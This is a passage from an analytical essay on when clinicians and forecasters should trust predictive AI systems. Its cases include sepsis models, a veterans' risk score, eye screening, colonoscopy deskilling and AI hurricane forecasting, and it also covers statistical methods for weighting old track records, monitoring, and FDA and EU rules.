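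All four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the unadjusted version at three hospitals near Boston, where it was running without showing its scores to staff. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged each stay by its highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By the second method, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. The first method overstates the model's accuracy partly because patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, compared with almost a week for those with it, so the model had little time to give a false alarm.

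Many hospitals mute alerts for some hours after one goes off, to spare staff from repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later true ones. A hospital could therefore make a fairly good model nearly useless by changing only how it delivers the alerts.

On this evidence, the second version deserves more trust than the first, but its alerts only justify checking on a patient. At least three out of four would be wrong if treated as diagnoses.

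### Two changes during the pandemic

The first version of the sepsis model was still in wide use when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched off the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

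The model may have remained as accurate as before. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy. The number of alerts was available at once, while accurate labels would have taken much longer. The alert count gave Michigan a good reason to stop deferring to the model, of the kind philosophers call an undercutting defeater.

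A risk score used by the US Veterans Health Administration has a much longer record. It estimates each veteran's chance of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days, and several of the agency's programmes focus on the highest-scoring tenth. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, calculated how well it would have performed each year on more than five million people. They found no significant change between the scores for 2016 and 2018. But by 2020, the share of flagged veterans who were hospitalised or died had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms.

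Kolla and colleagues' figures suggest that the share of correct flags fell because bad outcomes became rarer, not because the model got worse. The score flagged about 48% of the veterans who went on to have a bad outcome in both years, but the share of all veterans who had one fell from 3.8% in 2016 to 3.0% in 2020. Because the agency always flags a tenth of veterans, more of the flags had to be false. If the model had ranked veterans exactly as well in 2020 as in 2016, the share of correct flags would still have dropped to about 14.4%.

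So the model had kept nearly all of its ability to pick out the veterans most at risk. A user who wanted only a ranking could still have trusted it, but someone who took a flag to mean an 18% risk would have been misled. This may also be why refitting the model without the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift.

The pandemic cannot be the whole cause either. The largest yearly drop came with the scores from December 2019, and the 90-day period after those scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached American hospitals.

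Some changes are easier to detect early. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a monitoring method that found harmful changes in patients and laboratory tests at seven Toronto hospitals without needing to know the patients' outcomes. Retraining the models when the method detected such a change improved their accuracy during the pandemic. Garg and colleagues proved that no such method can catch every change. A fall in the number of bad outcomes, for example, may not show up in the inputs at all.

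### Systems that kept their accuracy

Sepsis models can stay accurate when they are moved to new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025) tested a model from Duke University's hospitals in four emergency departments of a community health system and found AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960. Emergency departments may be an easier setting, though. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins before a patient arrives than when it develops in hospital.

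Eye screening in India has a stronger record, because it covers several years of actual use. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and many patients in rural Tamil Nadu live far from an eye doctor. Google's software grades photographs of their retinas. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's grades with those of American specialists on 4,537 photographs from 45 sites, after it had screened about 600,000 people. The software identified 97.0% of the severe cases and correctly graded 96.4% of the rest as not severe. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, which was still enough to send those patients to a doctor.

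With only 146 severe cases in the sample, the true rate of missed referrals could still be about 2%. Google employees did much of the study, and it left out photographs on which the specialists could not agree, which were probably the hardest. Even so, the system lasted for good reasons. Its training data included photographs from Indian hospitals, and doctors grade the disease on an international scale, so developers and users meant the same thing by a severe case. The software also refers patients whose photographs it can't grade, which happened with 21% of all photographs and about a third of those from people over 60. This is expensive for the clinics, but a bad photograph leads to an appointment rather than a wrong answer.

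Each quarter, the team also had specialists grade about 400 randomly chosen photographs. Few hospitals do anything similar, so a system's good record at another hospital may be partly luck that nobody has checked for.

### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Unlike the sepsis and eye systems, which each answer one narrow question, Microsoft's MAI-DxO is meant to diagnose almost anything. It works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a comparison with generalist physicians in *Science*. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

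The system's lead over the physicians shrank from 47 points to 33 on the typical cases, because the physicians did better on them and the system did not. This fits Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that problems people find easy aren't always easy for AI. Either lead is large enough to make the system an epistemic authority for these physicians on these cases, but the lead might shrink further on the colds, sprains and anxieties that make up much of a general practitioner's work.

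The physicians' score also depends on how they are allowed to work. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that an earlier version of the system scored up to 85% on cases from the same journal. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that the 21 doctors in that comparison, who scored 19.9%, could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The two comparisons may differ in other ways, so reference materials may not explain the whole rise in the doctors' score from 20% to 36%. Neither comparison measured the effect of sending a difficult patient to a specialist, which most doctors can do.

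A simulation also leaves out much of what can go wrong with a patient. In the 2025 version, described in Nori and colleagues' *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a second language model answered questions from the case file and made up plausible results for tests the file didn't mention. A simulated patient of this kind doesn't forget symptoms or misunderstand questions, which Bean and colleagues' volunteers often did. Every journal case has a diagnosis worth publishing, but many real patients have nothing seriously wrong, and a system very good at finding rare diseases might put them through tests they don't need. Nobody treats a simulated patient, so the comparison can't show whether a correct diagnosis would have come in time to help.

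Tests on real patients' records address some of these objections. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases. The summary still recommends using such models only alongside doctors until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive.

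### When clinicians lose skill

If doctors start using such systems every day, their own accuracy may change too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish clinics had introduced software that marks possible growths on the video during bowel examinations. Their experienced doctors then used it for some patients and not others, depending on the date.

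In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the software and in 25.3% of those they examined with it.

The clinics may have ended up in the same position as the second hospital in the earlier worked example. A manager who compared only the later figures would conclude that the software helps, since 25.3% is more than 22.4% (although a difference of that size could easily be chance). But both figures are lower than what the same clinics achieved before they introduced the software. If the software caused the decline, it is now worth using partly because it made its users worse.

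The software may not have caused the decline in the doctors' unaided performance. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients were also different, and no clinic went without the software for comparison. Three months seems a short time for doctors who have each done thousands of examinations to lose a skill, and they may have paid less attention when the software was off. The finding is still worrying enough that other clinics should measure their doctors' unaided performance before they install the software.

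A loss of skill also makes it harder for a doctor to notice when the software fails, and a doctor who no longer examines cases herself has no disagreements to alert her. In the earlier example, the doctor was right 80% of the time, and when the software's accuracy fell from 95% to 60%, their disagreements rose from 23 cases in 100 to 44. If her own accuracy has slipped to 65%, the same fault raises disagreements only from about 37 cases in 100 to 47. That increase is half as large, and she has less reason to think the software is at fault.

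### How AI entered hurricane forecasting

Weather forecasters have long relied on physics-based models, which start from the present state of the atmosphere and calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. AI weather models, which WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) dates to around 2022, learn from past weather instead. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of global weather, to predict each state of the atmosphere from the one before. They repeat this step many times to make a long forecast. Google DeepMind also trained its hurricane model on the paths and strengths of nearly 5,000 past storms, according to the company's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025).

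The US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official American forecasts, began using AI models in June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the center now ranks DeepMind's model among its best tools. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, which gives people on the coast an extra day to prepare.

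Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports results that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, compiled for the 2026 season up to 6 September. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than every other publicly available model, and beat the official forecast by up to 30% at five days. It had also beaten the official forecast at most lead times in 2025.

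DeepMind's model only matched the official forecast of storms' strength, and the best results came from a method that combines several models and corrects their biases. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AI model has a much more uneven record. In 2025 it predicted storms' paths about as well as DeepMind's, but its forecasts of strength were worse than assuming each storm would behave like an average one. A forecaster who had trusted it on strength because of its record on paths would have badly underestimated dangerous storms.

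#### Forecasters who depart from the model

The center's forecasters see DeepMind's predictions before they issue their own, and weigh them alongside other models and their own judgement. In effect, they follow the total-evidence view. Their path forecasts would have been more accurate over these two seasons if they had copied the model, as the track-record argument for preemption implies.

But according to Lowry, the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials planning an evacuation can't use a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors, but at first its forecasts jumped around far more than the official one. Part of the 30% may therefore result from the center keeping its forecast steady. Since authority depends on the goal, the model could be an authority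 on where a storm will be in five days without being one on what to tell the public today.

The 2026 figures also cover an unusual set of storms. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that the first Atlantic hurricane of the season, Isaias, did not form until October. The results up to early September must therefore come from Pacific storms and from Atlantic ones that never reached hurricane strength. Conventional models at first predicted that Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle.

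### Weather outside the record

An AI weather model might fail on weather unlike any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several copies of an AI model called FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. One copy learned from all the data, and another learned from the same data with every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above removed. They then used each copy to forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

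The copy trained without strong storms could not forecast them accurately, because it had not learned from weak storms how strong ones develop. Yet it forecast the world's weather in general about as well as the other copies did, so its overall score did not reveal the problem.

The researchers also trained copies of the model without the strong storms from one ocean region, such as the North Atlantic. These copies had some success with Category 5 storms in that region, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. A model's success may therefore depend on whether its training data include a similar event from anywhere in the world. A second paper by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, on the flood in Dubai in April 2024, supports this. The rain was about twice the highest amount in the training data for that region, but DeepMind's GraphCast model predicted it eight days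 ahead. The researchers attribute this to comparable rain elsewhere in the training data.

In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with the European Centre's main physics-based model. The AI models had matched or beaten it on many standard tests, but the physics-based model had smaller errors on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more. A forecaster who chose between the models by their average scores would therefore have picked the less accurate one for record-breaking weather, when warnings matter most.

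#### A warmer climate

Climate change will produce more record heat, but it might also change ordinary weather enough to make a model trained on the past less reliable. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving three AI models starting conditions from simulations of the pre-industrial climate, today's climate, and a future one 2.9°C warmer. The models made skilful forecasts in all three climates, but in the warm one, two of them drifted towards the colder temperatures of the climate they were trained on.

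The success makes sense as a case of covariate shift. Warming changes which states of the atmosphere occur, but air obeys the same physics in any climate, so the right forecast from a given starting point stays the same. Most states in a warmer world also resemble something in the record. Problems arise with states that have no counterpart in the record, and reweighting past cases can't help with those either.

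#### Whether newer models do better

All these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have fixed at least one weakness. ERA5 divides the world into cells too large to capture the most violent winds near a storm's centre, so models that learned only from it tend to underestimate the strength of hurricanes. DeepMind's hurricane model also learned from measured wind speeds, which probably explains much of its better record on strength. Lowry reports that a correction the European Centre introduced in August 2026 cut its AI model's error on strength to a third when applied to the storms of 2025. The correction doesn't yet cover the sets of many forecasts that professional forecasters prefer.

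Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, was a hard test for DeepMind's model. While Melissa was still a tropical storm, about 40 of the model's 50 forecasts showed it reaching Category 5, as the center's forecaster Philippe Papin noted at the time. It later struck Jamaica as one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes ever measured. But Hurricane Patricia had been stronger in the eastern Pacific in 2015, so Melissa was extreme for the Atlantic but within the range of storms recorded worldwide.

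This makes Sun and colleagues' result on storms missing from the training data compatible with DeepMind's two good seasons. A season's average error comes almost entirely from storms of familiar strength, so it can't measure how well the model would forecast one stronger than Patricia. Until someone repeats the experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues with the 2026 models, forecasters have good reason to rely on AI for most storms and to give more weight to physics-based models when the forecast approaches a record.

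### Why forecasters find out sooner

Weather forecasters have close to ideal conditions for learning what to trust, by the standards Kahneman and Klein set for human intuition. They can check a five-day forecast after five days, and the center makes a new one every six hours.

Fast feedback alone can't explain why weather forecasting differs from hospitals, however. Whether a patient with a sepsis alert develops sepsis is also usually clear within days. Yet three years passed between the release of Epic's model and its validation by Wong, Otles and colleagues. Hospitals had the data to check the model throughout that time, but most didn't.

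The clarity of the outcome seems to matter more. Satellites and aircraft show where a hurricane is, so a vendor and its customers can't disagree by much about its position. Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about what sepsis is and when it begins, and that disagreement could lower the AUC from 0.87 to 0.47. A hospital that wants to check a sepsis model must first choose a definition, and the definitions easiest to compute depend on what doctors ordered.

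Forecasters can also check AI models against physics-based models, which make different mistakes. Physics-based models don't learn from past weather in the way AI models do, so an unprecedented storm is less likely to make both wrong at once. When the two forecasts differ, forecasters know before the storm arrives that something needs attention. The hospitals came closest to this when they ran the two versions of Epic's model on the same patients, though both versions came from one company and used similar records. Normally the check on a hospital's software is the doctor's own judgement, and Budzyń and colleagues' study suggests that this may weaken as doctors use the software.

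Weather services could also lose the alternative to their AI models. AI models need far less computing power for each forecast, and if they are better on average, a government might question whether to keep paying for the physics-based ones. Ending that funding would save money in ordinary years, but it would also remove the models that did better on record-breaking weather. Most AI models also still depend on a physics-based system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere.

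Even in weather forecasting, feedback is fast only for common events. Storms stronger than any on record may come decades apart, and these are the cases where the AI models' reliability is most in doubt. For these storms, forecasters get feedback no sooner than a doctor who waits months to hear about a missed fracture.

### What is missing without a control group

Forecasters can measure a hurricane model's accuracy by comparing what it predicted with what happened, because the forecast doesn't affect the hurricane. In a hospital, staff act on a model's prediction, and their actions can change both the patient's condition and how the records describe it.

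If a sepsis model raises 100 alerts and the records show sepsis in 20 of those patients, the number of correct alerts is still uncertain, because alerts can change treatment. Prompt antibiotics may have prevented sepsis in ten other patients, in which case 30 alerts were right. Or ten of the 20 may have met the definition of sepsis only because the alert led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the usual definition treats as signs of infection. In that case, only ten alerts were right. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that such orders may have inflated their results, but note that the rate of sepsis stayed the same after the new model arrived. This is reassuring, though the rate would also stay the same if the two effects cancelled out. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem because nobody at their hospitals saw the scores.

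The agency began using this version of the veterans' score in January 2019, and the share of correct flags fell most sharply in the scores from that December. This could be because staff used the flags to keep people out of hospital, since each success would have counted as a false alarm. The figures don't fit this explanation very well. Special care for flagged veterans should have reduced bad outcomes more among them than among the rest, but between the 2018 and 2019 scores, bad outcomes fell by about 15% among flagged veterans and by about 24% among the rest. Still, nobody can say what would have happened to the flagged veterans if staff hadn't seen the score, because there was no similar flagged group whose staff didn't see it.

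Accuracy figures also don't measure whether patients are better off. Boussina and colleagues (2024) found that the death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments in San Diego began using a model called COMPOSER. Other changes during that time, such as in staffing or the kinds of infection going around, could have contributed.

In a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) assigned 598 emergency patients to ordinary care or to care in which doctors and a pharmacist received flags from Epic's first sepsis model. The second group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the first, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. The model had a poor record elsewhere, but it seems to have helped in this emergency department, where somebody had the job of acting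 on its alerts. The trial was small, and the pharmacist may account for much of the improvement.

The effect of acting on a hurricane forecast is also hard to measure. Two seasons of results show that DeepMind's model predicts storm paths better than its rivals, but not how many lives an earlier and more accurate warning saves. To learn that, researchers would need to know what people would have done with the older forecast, which they can't observe for the same storm.

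## What evidence justifies deferring again

After conditions change, a hospital usually has a long record of its software's answers from before the change and a much shorter one from after it. Suppose the software was right on 950 of 1,000 old cases (95%) and 14 of 20 new ones (70%), and the doctor who uses it is right 85% of the time. Whether she should defer to it again depends on how much weight she should still give the old cases.

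### How much weight the old record deserves

A simple way to combine the two records is to give each old case a weight between 0 and 1. Statisticians often start the count with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. This amounts to a flat prior, which treats every possible accuracy as equally likely at the start.

| Weight on each old case | Right answers | All cases | Estimated accuracy |
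|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 + 950 + 14 = 965 | 1,022 | 94% |
| 2% | 1 + 19 + 14 = 34 | 42 | 81% |
| 0% | 1 + 0 + 14 = 15 | 22 | 68% |

Only the first estimate is above the doctor's 85%. The break-even weight for an old case is about 3.7% of a new one's, so she should defer only if the thousand old cases count for at least as much as 37 new ones.

The old record can't be used to decide how much weight it should still get, because it would contain the same 950 right answers whether the hospital's new scanner made no difference or ruined the software's accuracy. That weight has to be based on knowledge of what changed or on the new cases. *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) describes both options. Researchers can ask experts to set the weight in advance, or measure how far the old and new data conflict.

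The doctor could reasonably give the software's judgement full weight if the hospital had merely moved the scanner to another room. But software that was still 95% accurate would make six or more errors in only about one in 3,000 sets of 20 cases. To keep giving it full weight, the doctor would also need a reason to doubt that the new cases were typical, for example that colleagues had sent her only the difficult ones.

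Giving the old record zero weight makes sense if it was compiled for a different model or task. The vendor may have put an unrelated model behind the old name, or the hospital may now want the software to mark healed fractures. In either case, none of the assumptions that let accuracy carry over still holds.

Most changes lie somewhere in between. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the best predictions on average. For a single accuracy figure, it is:

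weight = 1 / (1 + 2ND)

N is the number of old cases, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If accuracy has fallen from 95% to 93%, a record of 1,000 old cases should get a weight of about 13%. If it has fallen to 89%, the weight is about 2%. The doctor doesn't know the new accuracy, but she may know how much similar changes have affected other systems. She can use that to guess D, while the new cases show which way accuracy has moved.

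Under this formula, the old record counts for at most 1/(2D) cases, however long it is. For a fall from 95% to 89%, that limit is about 22 cases. A vendor who answers a hospital's doubts with another 10,000 cases from before the change therefore adds almost nothing. Reznik also shows that counting a large, incompatible record in full is far worse than ignoring it.

A rough guess at D is enough for many purposes, because doubling the best weight makes predictions only slightly worse on average. This doctor needs a more precise estimate, because they shouldn't defer at a weight of 2% but barely should at 4%.

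A popular method uses the new cases to set the weight on the old record automatically. Shen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that, with enough data, this weight drops to zero if the old and new conditions differ at all, yet doesn't rise to one when they match perfectly. Reznik considers the drop to zero harmless, because a tiny weight on a huge record can still add up to the right number of cases. However, a weight below one wastes good evidence when the conditions match.

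Another of the methods in *From priors to performance* (2026) mixes a prior based on the old record with a vague one, and uses the new cases to adjust the weight on each. Suppose the doctor thinks that either nothing relevant has changed or the old record is useless. A result of 14 out of 20 is about 120 times more likely if the record is useless than if nothing has changed. She would still rate the software above herself only if she had been more than 99% sure beforehand that nothing had changed.

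So she should stop deferring for now, even though the software may still be more accurate than she is. It gave 14 right answers out of 20, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If it is 88%, she will need more than 800 new cases to have a good chance of showing that it is more accurate than she is.

### Rare errors that do great harm

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to errors that are rare and very harmful, such as clearing a patient with a broken neck. If the software makes such an error in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. So after n cases with no such errors, we can be 95% confident that their rate is below about 3/n.

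This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use it to plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculates that if none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000.

To show that software makes a dangerous error in fewer than one case in 1,000, a hospital needs 3,000 cases with no such error. If one error turns up, the hospital needs about 4,700 cases in all. The software also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. Software with a true error rate of one in 2,000, half the limit, would get through 3,000 cases without an error only 22% of the time.

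An error rate can be estimated only from cases in which the error could have happened. Software can miss a broken neck only in a patient who has one, so to show that it misses fewer than 1% of them, a hospital needs 300 patients with broken necks, and the software must detect every break. If one scan in 50 shows a broken neck, the hospital needs 15,000 scans. By the same rule, the sample for the Indian eye-screening software, which had 146 severe cases and no missed referrals, could not rule out a miss rate of about 2%.

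*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If the 3,000 error-free cases include 60 children, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1% (3/3,000) for patients as a whole but 5% (3/60) for children. The adults' cases can lower the children's figure only if there is reason to think that the software reads children's bones as accurately as adults', which again raises the question of how much weight to give cases of another kind. A hospital can't collect 3,000 cases for every group, so its doctors have to decide beforehand which groups are likely to differ and would be harmed most by errors.

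A run without recorded errors is also weak evidence if nobody looked for errors, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns about drug trials. A hospital that never follows up the patients its software cleared will record no missed fractures.

Some errors are too rare for any hospital to test for. Showing that a fatal mistake happens less than once in a million scans would take three million scans, which a hospital that reads 30,000 a year would need a century to read. If one such mistake would be intolerable, the hospital needs some other protection, such as a person who checks every scan of the neck.

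### From stored records to randomised trials

The quickest way to collect new cases is to run the software on the hospital's own stored records. The University of Michigan tested Epic's first sepsis model this way, and the AUC of 0.63 was reason enough to stop deferring to it. A good result would have been weaker evidence for deferring, because stored records already reflect what doctors suspected and did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cautions in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

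A silent trial is better evidence. The software processes live cases while the staff work without seeing its output, so it can't influence their decisions. This also exposes faults that stored records can hide, such as a blood result that reaches the software two hours too late. The test of Epic's second sepsis model near Boston was a silent trial, and it found about 24 false alerts for each true one when the researchers judged every prediction separately. But a silent trial can't show whether staff would have acted on the true alerts.

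A hospital has to let people use the software to learn that, and it can limit the risk by doing so in stages. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Hungarian screening service started with one clinic, then ran a larger pilot before using its software fully. Two radiologists read every mammogram as before. The software could only flag mammograms from women they had cleared, and another human reader then reviewed the flagged ones. This found between 0.7 and 1.6 extra cancers for every 1,000 women, which the screening would have missed without the software. The design can't show what would happen if the software replaced one of the two radiologists, which is how a clinic would save money.

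A randomised trial can provide this evidence by comparing people who work with the system against people who work without it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which software decided which mammograms needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 5.0 in the ordinary group, and that the software group needed 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have done harm, so the number of cancers that screening missed is more informative. Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026 that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the software group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the ordinary group, so the software group did at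 least as well.

This is the best evidence of the four kinds, but it takes so long to collect that it may be out of date by the time it is published. The trial stopped enrolling women in 2022, and the figures on missed cancers came more than three years later. By then, a vendor may well have replaced the version in the trial. Trials like it are also rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials that followed patients forward in time. Three devices had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

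A hospital doesn't need the strongest study design after every change. If the vendor has altered only the software, stored records may be enough to show that the system's answers are as good as before. If the change is in how alerts reach the staff, another test on stored records is nearly useless, and even a small trial with real users would be better.

### Watching for the next change

A hospital that resumes deferring to its software also needs a way to tell when to stop. Suppose the software is normally wrong in 5% of cases, and specialists check 100 randomly chosen answers each month. The hospital must decide how many errors in a month should set off an alarm.

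| Errors that set off an alarm | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average wait if accuracy falls to 90% | Average wait if accuracy falls to 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 29% | 2 months | 6 months |
| 12 or more | 5% | 3 months | 21 months |

With the lower threshold, a hospital that runs ten such systems can expect three or four false alarms a year, and staff who have investigated three and found nothing wrong may be slow to investigate the fourth. With the higher threshold, a small fall in accuracy could easily go undetected for more than a year. Checking more cases each month would help with both problems but take more of the specialists' time. The waiting times also exclude the time needed to establish the right answers, which in some fields nobody can establish.

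Some signals, such as Michigan's surge in sepsis alerts, are available sooner because they can be measured without knowing the right answers. An unusual number of alerts is a good reason to check a batch of cases early, though accuracy may not have fallen. A normal number is only slightly reassuring, because accuracy can fall without a surge in alerts.

Monitoring can also miss a change because it started in another system. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward afterwards. The first program's vendor releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward program now receives risk scores unlike those its makers tested it on, and may get worse even though it hasn't been changed. A hospital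 that checked only the updated program would see the improvement there and miss any decline in the ward program.

Someone must also have the authority to act on an alarm. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised buyers to work out how they would notice a device failing and who could switch it off. A hospital that hasn't decided who has that power before an alarm comes may keep using a failing system while its managers argue.

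### What regulators require

#### Planned changes in the United States

The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A company that wants to make a significant change generally has to apply again.

Since 2022, the law has let companies make changes without a new application if they plan them in advance. A company can submit a plan that describes each change, the tests that the new version must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes as long as the new version passes. In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), staff describe an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The company retrains it to work 20% faster and can release the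 new version because its accuracy stays at the level that the plan requires. When the company then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it must apply again because the plan doesn't mention that change.

These plans are optional, and the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding. But they have an advantage over testing after the fact, because the company must choose its pass mark before it sees the results.

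The plans cover only changes that the company makes. If a hospital's patients grow older, or its doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis, the device is the same as before and nobody has to apply for anything. The FDA has not yet responded to this problem with new requirements, but in September 2025 it asked the public how to measure devices' performance in use and detect a decline. Congress has told the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee devices after hospitals start using them.

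Devices based on generative AI, such as chatbots, are at an even earlier stage. The FDA published a discussion paper on them in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. Its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, highlights two questions that bear on deference. The FDA asks how a device maker could detect and respond to an update of a language model it builds on but doesn't control. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for thorough monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments with competing advice.

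#### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software and many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements for its intended purpose. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is roughly a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its purpose. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, and these data could reveal changes in the world as well as in the software.

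Schnurr illustrates how hard it can be to decide what counts as a substantial modification. A retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. This is likely to be a substantial modification, and whoever makes one may take on the provider's legal duties. The law is less clear if the retailer only starts using the software for every job it advertises, or lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist. Either change could make the software's rankings much less reliable without altering its code.

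A change that the first assessment covered doesn't require a new one, so a provider can save itself later work by giving the first assessment a broad scope. This does no harm if someone tests the software on everything in that scope. Otherwise, a retailer could use the software for jobs on which it has no track record.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Meanwhile, medical software must meet the EU's separate rules for medical devices.

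#### Operating conditions in aviation

Aviation regulators pay more attention to the conditions in which people use a system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes a similar requirement that developers define the operating conditions the machine-learning part of a system must handle. These defined conditions are close to Lange's validated domain. A system can leave such a domain without any change to its code, for example when an airline starts flying to airports with weather that the developers never covered.

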